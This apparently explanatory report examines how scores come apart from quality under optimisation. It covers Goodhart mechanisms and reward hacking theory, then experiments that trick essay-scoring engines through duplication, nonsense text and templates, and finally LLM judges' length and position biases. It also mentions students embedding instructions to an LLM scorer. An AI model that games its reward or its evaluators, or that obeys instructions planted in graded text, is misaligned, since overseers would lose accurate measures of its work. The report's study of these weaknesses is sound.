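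A score of 3 is high in this model, but half of it is probably padding. The expected quality is the score multiplied by quality's share of the variance, which here is 3 × 1/2 = 1.5.

Now suppose that only some students get coaching in how to pad, which raises the spread of padding to 2 without changing the students' ability. The variance of the score becomes 1 + 4 = 5. The score's correlation with quality falls to 1/√5, or 0.45, and the expected quality behind a score of 3 falls to 3 × 1/5 = 0.6.

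| Spread of padding | Correlation of score with quality | Expected quality behind a score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.3 |

The correlation falls because the coaching is uneven. If every student added exactly one point of padding, the correlation would stay at 0.71 and the ranking would not change. A score of 3 would then correspond to an expected quality of 1.0 instead of 1.5, which matters if the pass mark is fixed but not if the school admits the top fifty.

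### Four mechanisms

Coaching is only one reason a score can stop reflecting quality. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart requires no change in anyone's behaviour. Suppose a school gives a prize to the highest-scoring of 100 essays, and padding still has its original spread of 1. The winning essay will score about 3.5 on average, but its quality will average only about 1.8, because an essay that beats 99 others usually owes part of its score to padding. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which deals with the theory of artificial agents, treats it as the easiest of the four to overcome, because anyone who knows the size of the error can correct for it, as the calculation above did when it turned a score of 3 into an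 expected quality of 1.5. The two views are compatible because the correction gives the school a fair estimate of the winner's quality but does not show which of the losing essays were better.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation leads to cases unlike any in which people observed the original relationship. The forty long words that earned a 6 under the toy formula are an example. Longer words went with higher marks in the real essays Page sampled, but a regression fitted to those essays gives no reliable guidance on a list of words in random order.

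Sometimes the formula was too simple from the start. A straight line may fit the relationship between length and marks well from 100 to 500 words, even though the benefit of extra length levels off after that. In other cases the relationship changes beyond some point. If a student hands in more words than anyone could compose in half an hour, much of the text is probably memorised, and extra length becomes a bad sign. The same could happen with praise from a tutor. Students who get occasional encouragement may also persist more, but nobody can infer from ordinary lessons what happens when every sentence contains a compliment.

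Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the proxy in a way that does not affect quality. Students who read a lot tend to know rare words and argue well. If a teacher hands out a list of rare words to memorise, vocabulary scores will go up but the arguments will stay the same. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes a similar case with chatbots. If informative answers tend to be longer and better, a program trained to predict quality may learn to reward length. If it does, selecting answers by its score will produce longer answers that are no better.

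A proxy can also get worse when people change the cause it shares with the quality being measured. Suppose a school gets all its pupils to read equally widely. Their vocabulary and their arguments may both improve, but because the pupils no longer differ in how much they read, a marker can infer less about who argues well from the remaining differences in vocabulary. Manheim and Garrabrant make the same point with two tests. If a teacher trains general test-taking skills, the correlation between students' scores on the two tests will probably fall, but the students need not be worse off.

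Adversarial Goodhart involves people who know about the measure and have goals of their own. A student who mainly wants to pass might memorise the stock sentence about respect that raised scores in Walsh and Ivan's experiment. A company that sells automated tutors might ask for a rating only after the student gets an answer right. The Texarkana contractors are another example. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect when rewards cause it. The name comes from a story about colonial India in which the British paid for dead cobras and people bred the snakes to collect the money.

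The mechanisms often occur together. A student who pastes in a second copy of an essay to pass a test is pursuing her own goals, raising the word count without improving the argument, and producing a kind of text that was probably absent from the sample developers used to fit the engine.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the scheme's adversarial category is too broad to be of much use and that the regressional effect does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection is fair, because Goodhart was describing relationships that broke down, and awarding a prize does not change the relationship between score and quality across the 100 essays. Separating the regressional effect from the others is still useful, because a statistical correction is enough for the prize but fails after coaching, which changes the spread of padding that the correction depends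 on. A school that kept using the old correction would estimate a quality of 1.5 for a score of 3, when the true figure was 0.6.

### How students divide their time

In the model so far, each student has a fixed amount of padding. In practice, students choose how much to pad, and their choice depends on how much an hour of work raises their score. Suppose an hour spent memorising filler raises padding by 0.5, while an hour spent practising arguments raises quality by 0.2. A student with ten hours who cares only about her score will spend all ten on filler, because each hour moved from practice to filler adds another 0.3 points. This raises her score by 5 points but leaves her quality unchanged, whereas ten hours of practice would have raised both by 2.

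Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, created the standard economic model of this problem. In the model, a worker has several tasks, or one task with several dimensions, and the employer can measure some better than others. When the tasks compete for the worker's time, a stronger reward for the easily measured ones draws effort away from the rest. The paper illustrates this with the controversy over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Without being dishonest, a teacher can respond by spending more time on what the test covers and less on curiosity or clear speech.

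In a lecture summarised by MIT Sloan, Holmstrom said that weaker incentives are better when an employer wants to stop people from concentrating on whatever is easiest to measure. The student with ten hours shows why this can work. Suppose she also likes writing well for its own sake. Let w be the value she places on a point of score and v the value she places on a point of quality. An hour of padding is then worth 0.5w to her, and an hour of practice is worth 0.2w + 0.2v, so practice is worth more when v is greater than 1.5w. If the school makes the score count for less, w falls, and she will go back to practising once it has fallen far enough.

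This remedy depends on v. A student with no interest in writing well will, if she works at all, pad her essay for even the smallest reward. Weak incentives therefore work better in a class of willing students than in a licensing exam, and they don't help with a program trained only to raise the score.

### Gains before losses

Optimising a proxy often does some good before it does harm. Suppose the same student starts the year doing no preparation for her essays, then gradually puts in more time, split evenly between practice and padding, until she reaches her limit of ten hours a term. After that, she can raise her score only by replacing practice with padding.

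| Term | Hours of practice | Hours of padding | Gain in score | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 5.0 | 0.0 |

Her score rises every term, while her quality rises until the third term and then falls back to where it began. A school that compared the two only during the first three terms would see them rise together and conclude that it should reward the score more strongly.

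*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) examines the same pattern in reinforcement learning, where a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. The rise and fall occurred with high probability across a wide range of environments and pairs of true and proxy rewards. The paper also derives two training methods that provably avoid the fall. Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall with language models.

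Whether the student's fifth term counts as reward hacking depends on the definition. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes comparing the result of optimisation with a base policy, which is how people or programs ordinarily behaved before anyone optimised the proxy. Reward hacking occurs if the true reward ends up lower than it was under the base policy. If the student did no preparation before the school introduced the engine, a final gain of 0 does not qualify. If she used to practise for five hours a term, it does, because she has lost a full point of quality. This definition requires a proxy to correlate with the true reward under the base policy, but that correlation does not guarantee that the proxy will withstand optimisation.

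### Rare and very large errors

Whether quality keeps rising under selection depends largely on the tail of the error distribution, or how often very large errors occur. They are extremely rare under a normal distribution and much more common under a heavy-tailed one. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that if the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is large, the most likely reason is that one of them is extreme, not that both are fairly large. A very high score would then usually mean either extreme error or extreme quality.

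Suppose quality and padding both have a spread of 1, but one essay in 1,000 happens to contain a phrase that makes the engine add 10 points regardless of quality. A school then picks the highest-scoring essay from a pile.

| Essays in the pile | Average quality of the winner, no flaw | Average quality of the winner, with the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.0 |

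A bigger pile always gives a better winner when the scorer has no flaw, although each winning score overstates the essay's quality. The flaw makes the winner from a pile of 1,000 worse than the winner from a pile of 100, because the larger pile has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one essay with the phrase, and such an essay nearly always wins. A far larger pile would contain many essays with the phrase, and because each gets the same 10-point bonus, selection would begin to favour the better ones among them. Heavy-tailed errors have no such limit, so a longer search keeps finding bigger ones.

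El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analysed the general case with the same basic model, in which the measure equals the goal plus an error. They found only a very weak form of Goodhart's law when the error is normally distributed. The law is strong when the error follows a power law (a type of heavy-tailed distribution) with a thicker tail than the goal's. Among the top values of the measure, a higher measure then goes with a lower value of the goal. *Catastrophic Goodhart* finds that, in many cases, pushing the proxy to its limit leaves the true value no better than it would have been without any optimisation, but in others the true value grows without limit despite some error in the proxy.

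These results need care when applied to essays, because most scoring engines have a top mark. On a scale from 1 to 6, no error can exceed 5 points, so the tail cannot be heavy in the strict sense. But a flaw that gives a worthless text a 6 still produces the largest error the scale allows. The usual agreement studies could easily miss such a flaw. If it affected one essay in 1,000, it would probably not appear in a sample of a few hundred, and if nobody had yet triggered it, it could not appear at all.

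### Can a proxy be safe to optimise?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) asked when a proxy is completely safe to optimise. They call a proxy unhackable if increasing its expected value can never decrease the expected value of the true reward. This requirement is much stricter than it seems, as an example with invented numbers for a tutor's three possible replies can show.

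| Reply | Average rating | Average learning |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0 | 0 |
| Gives the answer | 3 | 1 |
| Asks a guiding question | 4 | 4 |

The ratings rank the replies correctly, so a tutor that always gives the highest-rated reply will do well. But a tutor that asks a guiding question half the time and gives no help the other half averages 2 for both rating and learning. If its developers change it to give the answer every time, its average rating rises to 3 and its average learning falls to 1. This happens because averages depend on how far apart the ratings are, and those distances don't match the differences in learning.

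Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is almost universal. If a system can mix its actions in any proportions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy in the same way as the true reward, or if one of the two is constant. But if the system must choose from a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist. When a proxy is hackable, the theorem shows that some increase in it would do harm, not that a particular student or training process will find that increase. For example, developers who raised the ratings as far as possible would end up with the guiding questions, which are also the best for learning.

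The size of the error also matters. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proves that if a proxy is never off by more than ε for any available option, the option with the highest proxy value is at most 2ε worse than the best one. Suppose an engine's mark is always within half a point of an essay's true quality. The best possible essay may be marked half a point too low and the top-scoring essay half a point too high, so the top-scoring essay is at most one point worse. But this guarantee requires the half-point limit to hold for every essay that anyone could submit. An agreement study measures errors only on the essays it tests, and errors may be much larger on essays written to get a high mark.

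A proxy can stay accurate when people optimise it if the only practical way to raise it is to improve what it is meant to measure. A teacher could check the fractions tutor by asking the student to add new fractions each time, none of them used in the lessons. Short of cheating, the student can do better only by learning to add fractions. The contractors in Texarkana could avoid teaching the skill because they knew the test questions. Even so, a good test of one skill can draw time away from others. If the school rewards only fractions, teaching time can shift away from geometry, which is the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described.

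Students can be led to give up padding if it earns fewer points an hour than practice, even if it still earns some. In the example with ten hours, an hour of padding earned 0.5 points and an hour of practice earned 0.2. If the engine's developers cut the credit for padding by more than 60 per cent, padding would earn less than 0.2 points an hour, and even a student who cared only about her score would practise instead. That is a reasonable target for an imperfect engine, though its developers may not know what students will try next.

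Weak pressure may also do little harm. If a teacher uses the flawed engine to pick the best of ten essays, the winner will be about as good as one picked by an engine without the flaw, because there is only a 1 per cent chance that any of the ten contains the phrase. That figure no longer applies if a student learns the phrase and tells her class.

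## What happens when students write for the scoring engine?

A student can exploit a flaw in a scoring engine only if she finds it or someone tells her about it. For more than twenty years, researchers have looked for such flaws by altering essays or deliberately writing bad ones, then comparing the scores. These experiments show what an engine would reward, but only evidence from live exams and classrooms can show whether students change how they write or teachers change how they teach.

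### Experts write to mislead e-rater

In an early study commissioned by ETS, *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) invited people to trick ETS's own scoring engine, e-rater, with essays for the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a test for admission to graduate school. Their summary of the study appears in *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014), a collection of ETS research on the exam.

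The 27 participants included students, linguistics professors and ETS's own writing assessors. Each received two GRE questions and a description of how e-rater works, including the cue words it detects. For each question, they were asked to write one essay that e-rater would score too high and one that it would score too low. Two trained readers then marked the essays without knowing what each writer intended.

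The writers expected e-rater to overscore 30 of the 63 essays, and it overscored 26 of those, 20 of them by a point or more. They were much worse at producing essays that e-rater would underscore, succeeding with only 10 of 24. Overscoring is the worry for an exam board, since students don't try to lower their marks.

The most successful tricks were crude. Some writers repeated the same paragraphs several times, while others repeated one paragraph with a reworded first sentence, a few changed words and the remaining sentences in a new order. E-rater also didn't penalise rambling or faulty logic when the essay had relevant vocabulary and complex sentences. *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 position statement by the National Council of Teachers of English, adds in its notes on the study that e-rater gave a 6 to some essays that merely agreed with an argument they were supposed to analyse.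 E-rater scored other essays too low, including some with subtle transitions or frequent literary allusions.

On these essays, e-rater's marks had much less to do with the readers' marks than usual, while the readers still agreed with each other. A 2010 study of ordinary GRE essays, also in the ETS collection, gives a rough comparison:

| Essays | Correlation between two human readers | Correlation between e-rater and a human reader |
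|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRE essays | .74 to .79 | .76 to .79 |
| Essays written to mislead e-rater | .82 | .37 to .42 |

The gap is large, although the two rows are not strictly comparable because the 2010 study used a later version of the engine. E-rater looks about as good as a second reader on ordinary essays, but a university can infer very little from that about how well it scores essays by people who know what it measures.

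ETS responded by adding flags that send essays with repeated text to a human reader. Wendler and Bridgeman also describe how ETS limited e-rater's role on the GRE. ETS used the engine to check one human reader's mark, and a second person read the essay if the two marks differed too much. Because the reported score came only from people, a student who fooled the engine gained nothing unless she also fooled the readers.

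### Perelman's nonsense essays

Les Perelman of MIT, a long-standing critic of automated scoring, went further in 2014 and tested essays with no meaning at all. He and three undergraduates built the BABEL Generator, which takes up to three keywords and produces nonsense full of long, rare words. A typical sentence reads "Portent, usually with admiration, will be consistent but not perilous to student." In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman (2020) recalls that the group needed only four weekly meetings to write the program, and that its essays got high scores from all four engines they could access. Pearson had refused him access to its engine in 2012 because he wanted to show why it didn't work.

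Perelman tested e-rater through a practice website where anyone could pay to have GRE essays scored. The generator normally wrote about 500 words, so he interleaved paragraphs from two essays generated from the same keywords to get close to the site's 1,000-word limit. All 38 essays he submitted scored at least 4 out of 6, and 16 got a 6.

All but two of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long. Perelman thinks such engines mainly reward length, and he argued in an earlier chapter that their agreement with human graders rests almost entirely on it. He points out that e-rater calculates an essay's organisation and development from the number and average length of its parts, which are roughly its paragraphs. He also cites a report that several early engines gave the 271-word Gettysburg Address only 2s and 3s.

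The Gettysburg Address is weak evidence, because Lincoln was not answering an exam question. The number of long essays among the 6s is suggestive, but it needs to be compared with the lengths of the 22 essays that scored lower. ETS's own research supports a more modest version of the claim. A study in Wendler and Bridgeman's collection found that e-rater tends to overvalue long essays compared with human readers, penalizes grammatical errors too lightly and occasionally undervalues content.

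Perelman compares proxies to a wall of books. A house with a full library probably belongs to a well-read person, but an interior decorator can buy books by the foot. The nonsense essays show that e-rater could give its top mark to a text with no argument, an extreme case of construct under-representation. They don't show that a student could exploit the weakness in a real exam, because nobody could run the generator in an exam hall, and on the GRE a human reader would have given the essay a very low mark.

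### A detector for nonsense

ETS had tried a milder attack in a 2014 experiment by Bejar and colleagues. A program replaced up to 5 per cent of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, as a student with a memorised list might. Between 80 and 90 per cent of the essays kept the same e-rater score. Perelman objected that 5 per cent of a 200-word essay is only ten words.

Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, used his generator to write over 100,000 essays on 100 questions from three high-stakes tests. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5, and none of its existing warnings for unusual essays went off. A 2016 version, which had new measures of coherence and grammar, gave many of them a 3. Cahill and colleagues accept that this was still much more than the essays deserved.

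They then trained a program to separate the nonsense from good-faith student essays with similar e-rater scores. Using the features e-rater already calculates, it classified all 41,260 essays in the test set correctly. The same features can give nonsense a high score because e-rater's regression adds them up, so each long word raises the score however many came before it. The detector could identify the nonsense by its rate of rare words, which was so far above any student's that the two groups did not overlap at all on the vocabulary measure.

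A detector used in a live exam must also avoid flagging honest students' essays. When Cahill and colleagues ran theirs on 434,656 real exam essays, it flagged fewer than 100. Human markers had given all but one of those a 1 or judged them unfit to score. ETS planned to send flagged essays to human readers, or to report a 0 on practice sites that had no human readers.

Perelman replied that the detector solves a problem that doesn't exist. Students can't use the generator, but they can memorise long words and pad their sentences, and he expects e-rater to keep giving them higher scores for it. Cahill and colleagues concede much of this, describing BABEL essays as an extreme case that no student is likely to reproduce. A detector trained on one program's output mainly learns to recognise that program's patterns, and Cahill and colleagues say that an essay with only some nonsense in it would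 be harder to catch.

They also tried a more general approach, measuring how closely the words in an essay are related in meaning. They calculated this from word vectors, lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar contexts. For one opinion task, the nonsense essays averaged 0.093 and the student essays 0.132, with almost no overlap. For a task that asked students to compare two sources, the student average was only 0.103 and the overlap was considerable. A threshold that caught most of the nonsense on that task would also have flagged many genuine essays.

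### Pasting an essay in twice

In October 2025, two ETS researchers showed that a much newer kind of engine had the same weakness to repetition as older engines. For *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM based Automated Essay Scoring*, Ravindran and Choi (2025) fine-tuned DeBERTa, a transformer, on 15,528 argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. Human markers had given each essay a single mark from 1 to 6. On 10,356 further essays, the engine's marks agreed with the human marks at a QWK of 0.87, well above the 0.70 benchmark.

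They then altered the test essays in seven ways and scored them again:

| Change to the essay | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Second copy pasted in | +0.93 |
| Second and third copies pasted in | +1.28 |
| Paragraph of fancy filler added | −0.05 |
| Ten words typical of high-scoring essays added | −0.09 |
| Ten words typical of low-scoring essays added | −0.13 |
| Blocks of text between line breaks shuffled | −0.06 |
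| All words shuffled | −2.10 |

Pasting in a second copy of the essay raised the scores of nearly 80 per cent of the essays by at least one mark after rounding. With three copies, about half gained one mark and 40 per cent gained two. The gains were largest in the middle of the scale, where many pass marks lie. Essays that human markers had scored from 2 to 4 gained an average of 1.3 to 1.5 points from tripling, while those scored 6 gained almost nothing, presumably because they were already at or near the top.

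Shuffling all the words lowered the best essays' scores by more than four points, so the engine was not simply counting words. But when Ravindran and Choi shuffled only the blocks of text separated by line breaks, the average score fell by just 0.06. They conclude that the order in which an essay makes its points may have little effect on its score. This test was rather weak, because an essay written as one block would have been left unchanged. Shuffling single sentences would be a fairer test.

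The filler, three sentences beginning "Conceptual dynamics often emerge through the oscillations of undefined frameworks", earned no extra marks. Ravindran and Choi suggest that the engine discounts words that don't fit the topic. The result is a reason for caution about correlations such as OPRAISE's finding that AI marks rose with range of vocabulary, because a feature that goes with high marks in ordinary essays may earn nothing when a student simply adds it. However, the filler was only 26 words long, whereas a second copy doubles the essay's length, so the experiment can't show whether more filler would have raised the mark.

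Ravindran and Choi acknowledge that any testing company could detect an exact copy with a few lines of code, and they describe the study as preliminary because it covered one model and one sample of filler. The duplicated essays matter mostly because they show the limits of the QWK of 0.87. The engine had learned to associate length with quality. Longer essays in the sample did tend to be better, so the agreement test could not show whether the engine was responding to length or to argument. A student who pads her essay by rewording her first point may benefit from the same weakness, and a search for exact copies would not catch her.

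### An engine that marked copies down

Walsh and Ivan published similar tests in March 2026 of their own engine, which combines an LLM with regression to score short answers about everyday situations. They report the effects as Cohen's d, which divides the change in the average score by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Version of the answer | Average score (1 to 5) | Cohen's d |
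|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.11 | – |
| Second copy pasted in | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| Summary of the situation added | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| Stock phrase about respect added | 3.28 | 0.16 |
| Rewritten in very simple language | 2.89 | −0.19 |
| Rewritten in the most complex language | 3.22 | 0.10 |
| Matched with another question on the same skill | 2.38 | −0.62 |
| Matched with a question on a different skill | 1.69 | −1.33 |

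Adding a summary of the situation made the answers 77 per cent longer but did not change their average score, so this engine did not reward length. Only very heavy misspelling lowered the scores noticeably.

Average scores rose with reading level when Walsh and Ivan used an LLM to rewrite the answers at six levels. They found negligible differences between versions up to about six school grades apart, but across the full range, from roughly third grade to the first year of college, the average rose almost steadily by a total of 0.33 points, about twice the gain from the stock phrase. The simplest versions were also some of the shortest, averaging 42 words, so they may have lost some content along with the long words.

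Off-topic answers lost many marks, but they lost fewer when the new question was about the same skill. Answers about collaboration still averaged 2.38 when Walsh and Ivan matched them with a different question about collaboration. Only 13 per cent of these answers received the lowest possible score, compared with 35 per cent of those matched with a question on another skill. A student who prepares one good general answer for each skill could therefore expect it to keep some of its score on a different question about that skill.

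Several things may explain why copies raised scores in one study and lowered them in the other. The most obvious is the engines' design. Ravindran and Choi trained theirs on whole essays and let it use anything that predicted the marks. Walsh and Ivan's regression could use only the features its developers had chosen, and a second copy adds no new evidence of collaboration. The studies also measured different things. Length predicts human marks in a timed essay, but the link may be weaker in a test of how someone would settle a quarrel. Finally, the original answers in Walsh and Ivan's study averaged just 54 words, so a repeated answer is easy to spot, and the GPT-5 models in their engine are far more capable than DeBERTa.

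The two studies differed in design, construct, text length and model, so they can't show which of these mattered. Until someone runs the school essays and their copies through an engine of Walsh and Ivan's type, it would be rash to conclude that LLM-based engines are safe from padding. Cahill and colleagues describe a 2014 study by Higgins and Heilman that tried extra length, words copied from the question and general academic vocabulary on three short-answer scoring engines. Some of these simple tricks had a significant effect, and the engines differed so much that Higgins and Heilman thought nobody could judge an engine's weaknesses from its design alone.

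Walsh and Ivan work for the company that runs the test, but they report results unfavorable to their engine, including the gain from the stock phrase. The larger limitation is that they chose their alterations in advance and applied each one mechanically, whereas a test-taker with a coach can combine phrases and keep whatever raises the score. Engines that rely on an LLM face a further risk, because a student can include instructions to the model in her answer to try to raise her mark.

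### Memorised templates

English-language tests offer the best evidence that real candidates write for the scoring engine. The results can decide whether someone gets a job, a university place or the right to live in a country, and software does much of the marking. In *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments*, Samant, Becker and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for Pearson, describe what has happened on the company's Pearson Test of English.

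Memorising a complete essay doesn't help much if the exam draws on a large pool of questions, so candidates instead learn a template, a fixed text with gaps for the topic. One that Samant and colleagues found online opens with a "colossal upsurge" in some belief, which the candidate fills in. A candidate asked about banning phones would write "schools should ban phones" in the gap, then continue with some 200 memorised words about benefits, horizons and perseverance. Coaching companies, forums and social media influencers promote such templates as a sure way to a high score.

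To detect templated responses, Pearson keeps a list of known templates and cuts them into short pieces, because candidates mix passages from several sources. A program compares the response with these pieces and with the wording of the question, allowing for small changes. It then counts the words that match neither to estimate how much the candidate wrote herself. A classifier uses these counts to determine whether the response relies heavily on templates.

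Samant and colleagues tested the detector on 106 responses that experts had labelled. It caught 32 of the 55 that relied heavily on templates (58 per cent) and flagged none of the other 51. Pearson had tuned it to protect honest candidates, even if that meant missing some offenders. The lack of false alarms is encouraging but not conclusive, because a detector that wrongly flags one in 20 responses would still have about a 7 per cent chance of flagging none of the 51.

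Human markers also struggled with the task. In a separate exercise with 4,000 responses, two markers agreed 77 per cent of the time on whether a response contained template text, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance. Markers often give a template the benefit of the doubt when they first see it, and recognise it only after reading nearly the same words in several other responses. A teacher who reads only one such essay would have little chance of noticing the template.

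The share of responses flagged by Pearson's template detector jumped with each new version and then declined over the following months. Pearson inspected recent responses and found that many candidates had switched to new templates rather than giving them up. Influencers were telling their followers that the "algorithm had changed". When Pearson updated its list, the flagged share rose and then fell again.

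Candidates changed what they wrote after the software changed, which is direct evidence that they adapt to a particular engine and not just to exams in general. But Pearson removed the percentages and dates from its graph, so outsiders can't tell whether templates are a minor problem or a widespread practice. The paper also doesn't report how many points a template was worth.

Samant and colleagues noticed an encouraging change in online videos, which increasingly warn candidates that a template alone won't earn a high score. The videos tell them to write about the actual question, put more than single words in the template's gaps and check their grammar. If templates earn less, candidates have to spend more of their preparation on writing English. Pearson has reduced how much an hour of padding helps the student with ten hours in the earlier example, but it has to keep doing so.

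### Changes in writing and teaching

GRE results also suggest that students memorise text, but they are weaker evidence of the engine's effect. According to Wendler and Bridgeman, e-rater scored essays from mainland China more than half a standard deviation higher than human readers did. ETS researchers found this puzzling, because essays from Taiwan showed no such gap. One explanation they offered, quoted by Perelman, is that coaching schools in mainland China have students memorise long passages. The engine scores such a passage highly because it may be grammatical and well organised, but a human reader may notice that it has little to do with the question.

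ETS examined the gap again in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (Ramineni and Williamson, 2018). According to the report, as quoted by the blog TOEFL Resources in *TOEFL Gangnam Style Part Four*, readers found that "shell text" (generic memorised passages) was common in essays by test-takers from China. This supports the coaching explanation, but e-rater scores grammar leniently and favours long essays, which could produce part of the gap without any memorising.

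Memorised text also does not show that candidates were aiming at a machine, because people prepare for human markers too. Perelman cites a case from 1983 in which readers at Brooklyn College found a batch of placement essays that used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order in paragraph after paragraph. Those students had evidently learned a formula, even though people were marking their essays. The readers noticed it, whereas Perelman believes an engine would have rewarded the connectives.

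The claim that automated scoring harms teaching has much weaker support. Perelman predicts that if machines mark important exams, teachers will have to make students memorise word lists and inflate their prose. NCTE says that machine scoring compels teachers to neglect what matters most in writing and teach what matters least. Neither measured this effect, though the argument is plausible and matches the economic model in which rewarding the easily measured part of a job draws effort away from the rest. The study of Californian schools that used Turnitin's Revision Assistant followed results on a state test, which can't show whether students had begun to write for the tool.

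A convincing study would have to separate the effect of the engine from the effect of the exam. NCTE itself says that high-stakes writing tests leave students no time to read, talk with others and revise, and that they distort teaching whoever marks them. If teachers in a state with machine marking drill their classes in five-paragraph essays, the cause may be the exam rather than the software. A better study would follow schools that take the same exam, some of which switch from human to machine marking. Researchers could collect ordinary coursework from both groups before and after the switch, and have readers who don't know which school it came from judge whether the arguments got worse.

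## How are conversations scored, and what do those scores reward?

An essay is a finished text by one writer, and students in an exam usually answer the same question. In a conversation, the quality of a reply depends on the other person. "You need a common denominator" may be the hint one student needs but mean nothing to another. The result may also appear only after the conversation has ended, as with the fractions tutor.

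Most remarks also have many good replies. When the student suggests that one half plus one third makes two fifths, a tutor could explain common denominators, draw a diagram or ask whether two fifths is more than one half. (Two fifths is less, so it can't be the sum.) *MMTutorBench* (2025), a benchmark for maths tutors, points out that tutoring has no single correct answer for a program to match.

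### Word overlap with a reference reply

In the early 2010s, chatbot researchers borrowed scores from machine translation. The best known, BLEU, counts how many of a reply's words and short phrases also appear in a reference reply, usually one a person wrote.

Suppose the reference reply to the student is "You need a common denominator. What is one half in sixths?" If a tutor writes "You need a common denominator. What is one half in fifths?", ten of its eleven words match the reference, although the question won't help the student. If it instead asks "Is two fifths more or less than one half?", only three of its nine words match.

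*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) compared several such scores with human ratings. The best score on Twitter conversations was a version of BLEU that counts single words and word pairs. Its rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.36 on those conversations and 0.04 on technical conversations about Ubuntu, a computer operating system. When Liu and colleagues split the human judges into two random groups, however, the groups' ratings correlated at about 0.95 on both sets.

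Even the weak correlation on Twitter depended partly on punctuation and very common words, which carry little meaning. It fell from 0.36 to 0.20 when Liu and colleagues removed them. BLEU scores were also lower for replies whose length differed more from the reference, but human raters scored those replies almost the same as the rest.

### An LLM judge that prefers long replies

An LLM judge doesn't need a reference reply. In AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark, the tested chatbot answers 805 requests. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with a baseline answer from GPT-4 Turbo and gives the probability that the tested chatbot's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the chatbot's win rate.

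AlpacaEval's designers knew that the judge preferred longer answers, but they left this alone because people in their data had similar preferences. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how easily a developer could exploit it. They told chatbots either to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible, then compared the win rates before and after a correction for length:

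| Chatbot | Type of win rate | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Ordinary | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Length-controlled | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | Ordinary | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1 | Length-controlled | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

GPT-4 Turbo's detailed answers beat its standard answers 64 per cent of the time, although the prompts differed by only one sentence.

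### How length control works

The correction estimates what the win rate would be if both chatbots' answers were the same length. It uses logistic regression, which predicts a probability by way of the log-odds, a scale on which 0 means an even chance. Leaving out a term for how hard each request is, the model is:

log-odds of a win = quality difference + length weight × tanh(extra length ÷ spread)

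The spread is the standard deviation of the length differences. The tanh function rises quickly at first and levels off at 1, so each further increase in length counts for less. The regression can separate length from quality because a chatbot's answers are much longer than the baseline's on some requests and about the same length on others.

Suppose the regression finds a quality difference of −0.4 and a length weight of 1.2 for a new chatbot:

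| Extra length of the answer | Log-odds of a win | Chance of a win |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.40 | 40% |
| One spread | 0.51 | 63% |
| Two spreads | 0.76 | 68% |

If the chatbot's answers are typically one spread longer than the baseline's, it wins about 63 per cent of the comparisons and looks better than the baseline. With the extra length set to zero, its length-controlled win rate is 40 per cent.

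This is a fair estimate only if extra length doesn't make an answer better. When a request needs a long answer, the correction takes away credit that the chatbot earned. A developer could also exploit the correction by cutting answers short on requests the chatbot was going to lose anyway, so that the regression would attribute the losses to length. Dubois and colleagues therefore limit how large the length weight can get.

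The correction also works unevenly. For GPT-4 Turbo, the gap between concise and detailed answers shrank from 41 percentage points to 10, but for Claude 2.1 it shrank only from 15 to 12. Some of the remaining gap may be justified, since a very concise answer can leave out something useful. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found a similar weakness in the correction when it was applied to a small chatbot trained to follow instructions about length. The chatbot's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23 to 29 per cent when only those instructions changed.

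### Position and the judge's own style

A judge may also favour whichever answer comes first. AlpacaEval puts the two answers in random order, which stops either chatbot from benefiting but doesn't make the judge more accurate. Suppose one chatbot deserves to win 80 per cent of the time, but the judge picks the first answer regardless of quality in a fifth of the comparisons. With random order, the chatbot wins half of those comparisons. Position bias therefore lowers its win rate to 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 50 = 74 per cent, which makes the two chatbots look more alike than they are.

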